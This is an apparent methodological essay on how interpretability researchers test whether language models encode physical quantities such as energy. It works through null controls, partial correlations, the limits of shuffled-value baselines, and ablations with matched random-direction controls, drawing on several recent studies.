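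For the energy study, the split would have to put each trajectory entirely in one half. If a researcher chose a coordinate using the odd-numbered steps and tested it on the even-numbered ones, both halves would contain the same 20 energies. A coordinate that was steady within each trajectory and matched the energies by chance in the first half would match them again in the second, and the chance correlation of 0.74 would look like a replication.

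Choosing a coordinate on ten of the 20 trajectories and testing it on the other ten avoids selection bias but leaves little data for either step. In the first group, the best of 5,120 steady coordinates would reach a correlation of about 0.92 by chance, so a coordinate that really tracked energy with a correlation of 0.8 would probably not be chosen. In the second group, a single coordinate would need a correlation of at least 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. With so few trajectories, it would be better to use all 20 and compare the largest correlation with the largest found after shuffling the energies, although the threshold of about 0.82 would still be too high to reliably detect a coordinate with a true correlation of 0.8.

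## Whether beating the control shows that the concept is encoded

Suppose a researcher shuffles the 20 energies among the trajectories a thousand times, and no shuffle produces a correlation as high as the best one with the real energies. Chance is then an unlikely explanation. But the coordinate may track something related to energy rather than energy itself, and the model may not use the coordinate to forecast. A researcher might therefore be making any of three separate claims.

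| Claim | Meaning in the energy study | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A coordinate follows energy more closely than chance allows | A null control that varies as energy does |
| Specificity | It follows energy itself, not just a related quantity | Comparisons with rival quantities, or data in which they come apart from energy |
| Use | The forecasts depend on the information about energy in that coordinate | Interventions on the activations, with controls of their own |

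Beating random values can only support a claim of association. Song and colleagues also ran several tests relevant to whether the association is specific to the concept and whether the model uses the information, but some of these tests appear only in the first version of their study.

### Correlations that follow from the definition of energy

The first version found that among the top 1% of autoencoder units, correlations with total energy rose and fell along with correlations with kinetic and potential energy, but much less with those for the random values R. It used the term "synchronization strength" for how closely two sets of correlations rose and fell together.

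The definition of energy guarantees some of this difference. Total energy is E = T + V, where T is kinetic and V is potential energy, so for any feature a,

cov(a, E) = cov(a, T) + cov(a, V)

Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariances into correlations:

r(a, E) = (σ_T/σ_E) · r(a, T) + (σ_V/σ_E) · r(a, V)

A feature's correlation with total energy is therefore a weighted sum of its correlations with kinetic and potential energy, whatever the feature encodes. If kinetic and potential energy are uncorrelated and have the same spread, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. A feature that correlates with kinetic energy at 0.6 and not at all with potential energy then correlates with total energy at about 0.42.

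We can also calculate how much synchronization to expect from features unrelated to energy. Across many such features with independent readings, the correlation between r(a, E) and r(a, T) equals the correlation between E and T, which is 0.71 in this example. If the researcher uses absolute correlations, keeping only the top 1% of features narrows the range of r(a, E) and lowers the figure to about 0.3. For R, it is about zero with or without this selection.

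A fairer comparison would split the total energy into two arbitrary parts:

1. For each trajectory, calculate the kinetic share of the energy, T/E, at every step.
2. Give each trajectory the series of shares from another trajectory.
3. Multiply the borrowed shares by the trajectory's own energy to get a false kinetic energy A, and let the false potential energy be B = E − A.
4. Calculate the synchronization strength of E with A and with B, and repeat with other pairings of trajectories.

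If a trajectory has a total energy E of 10 and kinetic shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its kinetic energy T is 2, 5 and 8. With borrowed shares of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, A is 6, 9 and 4, and B is 4, 1 and 6. A and B add up to E, as T and V do, but they don't describe how the masses in that trajectory move. If T and V had more synchronization with E than A and B did, adding up to E couldn't fully explain the synchronization. The revised version of the study leaves out synchronization strength.

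### Comparing energy with its rivals

The revised version instead compares energy with the position and velocity of the third mass, whose position the model has to predict, and with the squares of both. These comparisons are sensible because kinetic energy includes the term ½m₃v₃², so a coordinate that tracks only the squared velocity of the third mass will correlate with the kinetic energy of all three.

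The correlations with kinetic and potential energy peak in Qwen3's middle blocks, unlike those with position and its square, but this peak may be specific to Qwen3. When Song and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, the strongest correlations differed in size and in where they occurred. They say they can't tell which difference between the models is responsible.

They also plot the highest correlations for each quantity separately, so a reader can't tell how strongly the best coordinate for energy also follows a rival. A partial correlation would show this. It measures how closely a coordinate a follows energy after the researcher removes whatever a linear relation with the rival x can account for:

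r(a, E | x) = [r(a, E) − r(a, x) · r(E, x)] / √[(1 − r(a, x)²)(1 − r(E, x)²)]

Suppose a coordinate correlates with energy at 0.5 and with squared velocity at 0.8, and energy correlates with squared velocity at 0.6. The partial correlation between the coordinate and energy, controlling for squared velocity, is (0.5 − 0.48)/0.48, or about 0.04. The original correlation of 0.5 might be far above chance, but nearly all of it comes from squared velocity.

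An obvious rival explanation for a correlation can be easy to miss. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied physics-informed neural networks, which take a position x and a time t and are trained to output the solution of a physical equation at that point. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last hidden layer and correlated the units with physical quantities. The highest correlation, averaging 0.943 over three networks, was with x − 30t in an equation for a wave that moves at speed 30. These networks had failed to solve the equation, with errors of about 95%, even though the correlation makes them look as if they had discovered the one quantity that the exact solution depends on.

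If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, then 30t varies about 15 times as much as x, and x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with time. Any unit that correlates with x − 30t at 0.943 must correlate with time alone at 0.92 or more in absolute value. Time is one of the network's two inputs, so finding it in the hidden layer is unsurprising. The 0.943 correlation was over 120 standard deviations above what Patil and colleagues got by shuffling the quantity's values, but a comparison with shuffled values cannot distinguish x − 30t from t.

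One rival missing from the quantities that Song and colleagues report is oscillation frequency, which the rescaled text preserves.

### Valid and failed forecasts

If the model needs energy to forecast well, the correlations with energy should be weaker when its forecasts fail. To test this, Song and colleagues sampled 500 trajectories, which gave them enough failures to compare 20 failed forecasts with 20 valid ones. Correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian were weaker for failed forecasts, but correlations with the third mass's position and its square were stronger. The researchers suggest that when the model fails, it encodes surface patterns more strongly than physical concepts.

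In most failed forecasts, the model predicted nearly the same number repeatedly. The high correlations with position may result from this particular kind of failure, and forecasts that fail in other ways, such as by getting the timing of the oscillation wrong, might not show the same correlations.

The weaker correlation could also be a result of the failed forecasts instead of their cause. At each step, the researchers supply the true positions of the first two masses and have the model predict the third. If the model's earlier predictions stay in the text it reads, a failed forecast gives it wrong positions from then on, and activations based on wrong positions will correlate less with the real energy. The researchers could avoid this by comparing only the activations before the first predicted number, when the model has read only true positions. That would leave just 20 readings per group,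 though, so they would need more trajectories.

The failed trajectories may also differ physically from the valid ones. For example, if their kinetic energies varied less, the correlations could be lower even if the model represented kinetic energy equally well in both groups. Matching the groups on energy and oscillation frequency would help rule this out.

### Which coordinates affect the forecast

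In the first version, Song and colleagues tested whether the forecasts depend on units correlated with total energy. They used ablation, which means removing part of a network's activations and measuring the effect on its output. In the four blocks whose units had the highest average correlation with total energy, they set the top 1% of units to zero and measured how much the forecasts worsened. They present the result as evidence that accurate prediction depends on these units. But zeroing about 100 active units might worsen the forecasts whatever the units encode, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of zeroing equally active units unrelated to energy.

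The revised version replaces ablation with gradient attribution. Each coordinate h of the residual stream gets a score

attribution = h · ∂S/∂h

where S is the sum of the log-probabilities of the digits in the predicted position. The score estimates how S would respond to a small proportional change in h. If h is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the attribution is 0.6, and increasing h by 1% raises S by about 0.006.

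Song and colleagues ranked the 5,120 coordinates in each block by their correlation with a quantity and divided them into groups of equal size, from 1 to 64 coordinates. For each group, they calculated the average absolute correlation and the typical size of the attribution, and they fitted a line through the groups. A positive slope means that coordinates more strongly correlated with the quantity tend to affect the prediction more. For the energy-related quantities, the largest positive slopes were in the middle blocks during valid forecasts. The slopes were generally near zero for failed forecasts, and for position and velocity in both kinds of forecast. Song and colleagues conclude that the model uses the energy-related coordinates, whereas those for position and velocity in the lower blocks passively reflect the input.

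This is the best evidence of use in the revised study, but it has several weaknesses. One is that attribution includes a coordinate's average, while correlation ignores it. A coordinate that stays between 99 and 101 can have a large attribution because a 1% increase is a large change, even though only its tiny variation could track energy. Leaving out the groups with the highest 10% of attributions, as in the main analysis, reduces this problem. Multiplying the gradient by the coordinate's distance from its average would remove it.

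Gradients also shrink when a model is confident. Raising the model's internal score for a digit increases the digit's log-probability only a fiftieth as much when its probability is 99% as when it is 50%. If the model is confident when it repeats the same number, all the attributions in failed forecasts will be small, and so will the slopes. The comparison between energy and position within valid forecasts doesn't have this problem, because both slopes use the same gradients.

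The slopes cover eight quantities, but not R. Steady coordinates tend to have the strongest chance correlations with a constant energy. If they also have larger attributions, shuffled energies could produce a positive slope too. Running the shuffled energies through this analysis would show how large a slope to expect by chance.

Even a slope well above that level would show only that the coordinates matter. A coordinate that follows the phase of the oscillation, for instance, would correlate with the Lagrangian and help predict the next position even if the model did not use the Lagrangian. Song and colleagues are more careful in their supplement than in their main text, writing that the representation "may play a causal role."

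### Features that pass the null control but fail the ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a feature that passes a null control also passes a test of use. It defines three rates for judging any test that researchers use to accept a scientific claim:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass the test.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that pass.
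- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the known empty ones, that also pass a separate test of something the claim implies.

In the energy study, comparing energy with R addresses null acceptance. To measure positive acceptance, the researchers could add a weak energy signal to a few coordinates and see whether their search finds those coordinates.

A test can sound reasonable and still accept most of the empty candidates it is given. Physicists often simplify a system by describing it with fewer variables, and they want the simplified description to predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, because zero stays zero. It passed this self-prediction test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but failed on all 129 when it also had to preserve certain measurable quantities. In a separate set of 24 systems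 with known answers, self-prediction alone accepted 47 of 72 empty descriptions. The two requirements together accepted none of the empty descriptions and all 24 genuine ones.

Something similar happened when the researchers fitted a linear map from one language model's activations to another's. They accepted the map if either R² or a similarity score called CKA was above 0.5. Randomly rotating the map lowered its median R² from 0.82 to −0.96, but CKA stayed at 0.61 because it compares the two sets of activations without using the map. The test accepted 12 of 20 rotated maps. The researchers then changed one model's activations, used the map to make the corresponding change in the other, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. This test rejected every rotated map and accepted the original in all four pairs of models.

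The sparse autoencoder experiment shows the opposite problem, in which a test rejects every null but doesn't establish the claim. The researchers trained autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labeled each unit with the next token it was most associated with, as measured by

enrichment = P(token | unit active) / P(token)

and accepted units with an enrichment above 4. For each layer, they tried four null features: a random direction, a real unit's direction with its coordinates scrambled, the same direction with added noise, and a unit that almost never fired. All 16 failed, so the null acceptance rate was zero.

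They then took the 150 most enriched units from each layer and subtracted each unit's contribution from the model's activations, using text that had played no part in choosing the units. If a unit really helps predict its token, removing it should increase the model's prediction loss more where that token comes next than elsewhere. The score was

S = (loss increase at the token − loss increase elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

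and a unit passed if S was above 1.96 and the loss at the token had increased. For comparison, the researchers applied the same test to matched units, which fired about as often and as strongly but had a different token as their label. They also tested a positive control, the direction in the activations that should most directly affect the token's probability.

| Layer | Enriched units that passed | Matched controls that passed | Positive controls that passed | Positive controls with the opposite effect |
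|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Across all four layers, 45% of the enriched units passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls (95% confidence interval for the difference, 29 to 58 percentage points). Enrichment is therefore evidence that a unit affects its token, but more than half of the units that passed the null control had no detectable effect of this kind.

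The 0.005 rate slightly exaggerates the contrast because each enriched unit had three matched controls, and the researchers counted them as passing only if at least two of the three passed. With one control per unit, the rate is 0.02, about what we would expect from chance with a cutoff of 1.96. This barely affects the conclusion.

The 0.45 is harder to interpret. Of the 600 selected units, the researchers could not test 191 because their tokens were too rare in the text set aside for the ablations. Of these, 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Counting all the untestable units as failures would lower the rate to 0.31. When the researchers instead activated units where they were normally inactive, 0.65 of the units passed, and 0.70 passed at least one of the two tests. But they ran no matched controls for activation, so we don't know how many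 unrelated units would have passed that test.

In Pythia-410M, removing the positive control often had the opposite of the intended effect, so it couldn't show how sensitive the ablation test was. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched units. If it were equally sensitive to both, low sensitivity would explain only a small part of why the other enriched units weren't supported. But the positive controls were chosen for their direct effect on the token, so the test would more easily miss a real unit with a weaker effect.

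The null features were also too easy to reject. None had an enrichment above 1.2, whereas the units that supplied the directions for the scrambled and noisy versions scored between 137 and 187. The nulls probably scored low because most of them were active too often. Enrichment can't exceed 1/P(unit active), so a feature that is active on more than a quarter of tokens can't reach 4, however closely it follows a word. Nulls that were active as rarely as the real units would have been a stricter test. The paper acknowledges that its null features test little.

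The researchers committed to an analysis plan on September 1, 2026, but made several changes after seeing the first results, including redefining a unit's token. The first run gave rates of 0.46 for enriched units and 0.07 for matched controls. The results after the changes were similar, so the changes are unlikely to have created the main finding.

### Interventions need controls too

An ablation can mislead whether or not it changes a network's performance. Suppose a network stores the same quantity y in two coordinates, so its activations are (y, y), and a probe reads the first one. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y). If the network's output depends on the first coordinate, performance drops even though y is still available in the second. If the output depends on the second, performance stays the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on y.

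*Refit the Probe* uses this example to explain a result from small networks trained to track brackets and other sequences. After removing the direction that a probe had found, the researcher trained a new probe on what was left. In the bracket task, the removal reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe was 100% accurate. In a parity task, where the network must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, new probes could still decode the information after one direction was removed, even though the removal lowered accuracy by at most a few percent and so made the information seem irrelevant.

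The paper therefore recommends removing directions one at a time, training a new probe after each removal, until no linear probe beats chance. This can take many directions, and removing many directions damages a network whatever they encode. The table compares this damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Each layer has 128 dimensions, and damage is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network lost.

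| Task and network | Directions removed | Damage, probe directions | Damage, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 on average | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Brackets, LSTM | 32 | 0.571 | 0.281 |

In the parity task, removing random directions did almost no harm, so the network clearly depended on the directions that the probes had found. In the bracket task, removing 100 random directions did more than half as much damage as removing 100 probe directions. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed all the damage from removing the probe directions to the loss of the bracket count.

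In one training run of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, removing 23 directions in the last of the network's four layers lowered a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. Because this was the last layer, the answer must have come from the activations that remained. They probably still contained the parity in a form that a linear probe couldn't read, so the network may still have used it.

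The paper also found that the layer with the most accurate probe wasn't the one most sensitive to ablation. In a larger Mamba model fine-tuned on brackets, the best probe, in layer 23, was 99.0% accurate, but removing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points. In layer 19, the same kind of ablation lowered it by 46.3 points. A peak in correlation, such as the one in Qwen3's middle blocks, is therefore weak evidence of where a model depends on a quantity.

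Control features have to match the feature under study in the respects that affect the result. Demircan and colleagues, for example, compared their ablations with ablations of the least correlated features, which may also have been less active. Patil and colleagues tested whether removing a unit that correlates with a physical quantity has a more localized effect than removing other units, measuring localization by the smallest fraction of the domain that contained 80% of the effect. For each unit, they chose the ten controls with the most similar average activation and decoder length. All the decoder directions have length 1, so the matching depended only on average activation.

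Matching the average activation isn't enough here. A unit with an activation of 1 over a tenth of the domain has the same average as one with an activation of 0.1 everywhere. But 80% of the effect comes from 8% of the domain for the first unit and from 80% of the domain for the second.

The effect of removing a unit k in this study is

Δu = α · z_k · (W_out d_k)

where z_k is the unit's activation at each point, d_k is its direction, W_out is the network's final linear step and α is the strength of the ablation. Only z_k varies over the domain, so a map of the effect has exactly the same shape as a map of the activation. The ablation therefore adds almost nothing to the correlation as evidence about where the unit matters.

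The results of the comparison are also unclear. Patil and colleagues define a unit's advantage as its own fraction minus the average for its controls, so a negative number means its effect is more localized than theirs. By this definition, the correlated units did better for only two of the six equations, and the average advantage was +0.032. Yet they treat positive numbers as successes, including the largest, +0.125 for the wave that moves at speed 30. Either the signs are reversed somewhere or the controls' effects were more localized for most of the equations.

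For energy, a convincing ablation would need more than 20 trajectories, so that researchers could train an energy probe on some and test it on others. The 500 that Song and colleagues sampled would be a good start. Researchers could remove directions until new probes no longer predicted energy, then compare the resulting forecasts with those made after removing the same number of random directions with similar variance. They would also need to check that probes for squared velocity and oscillation frequency still worked. If either probe failed, the loss of that quantity, rather than of energy, could explain worse forecasts.
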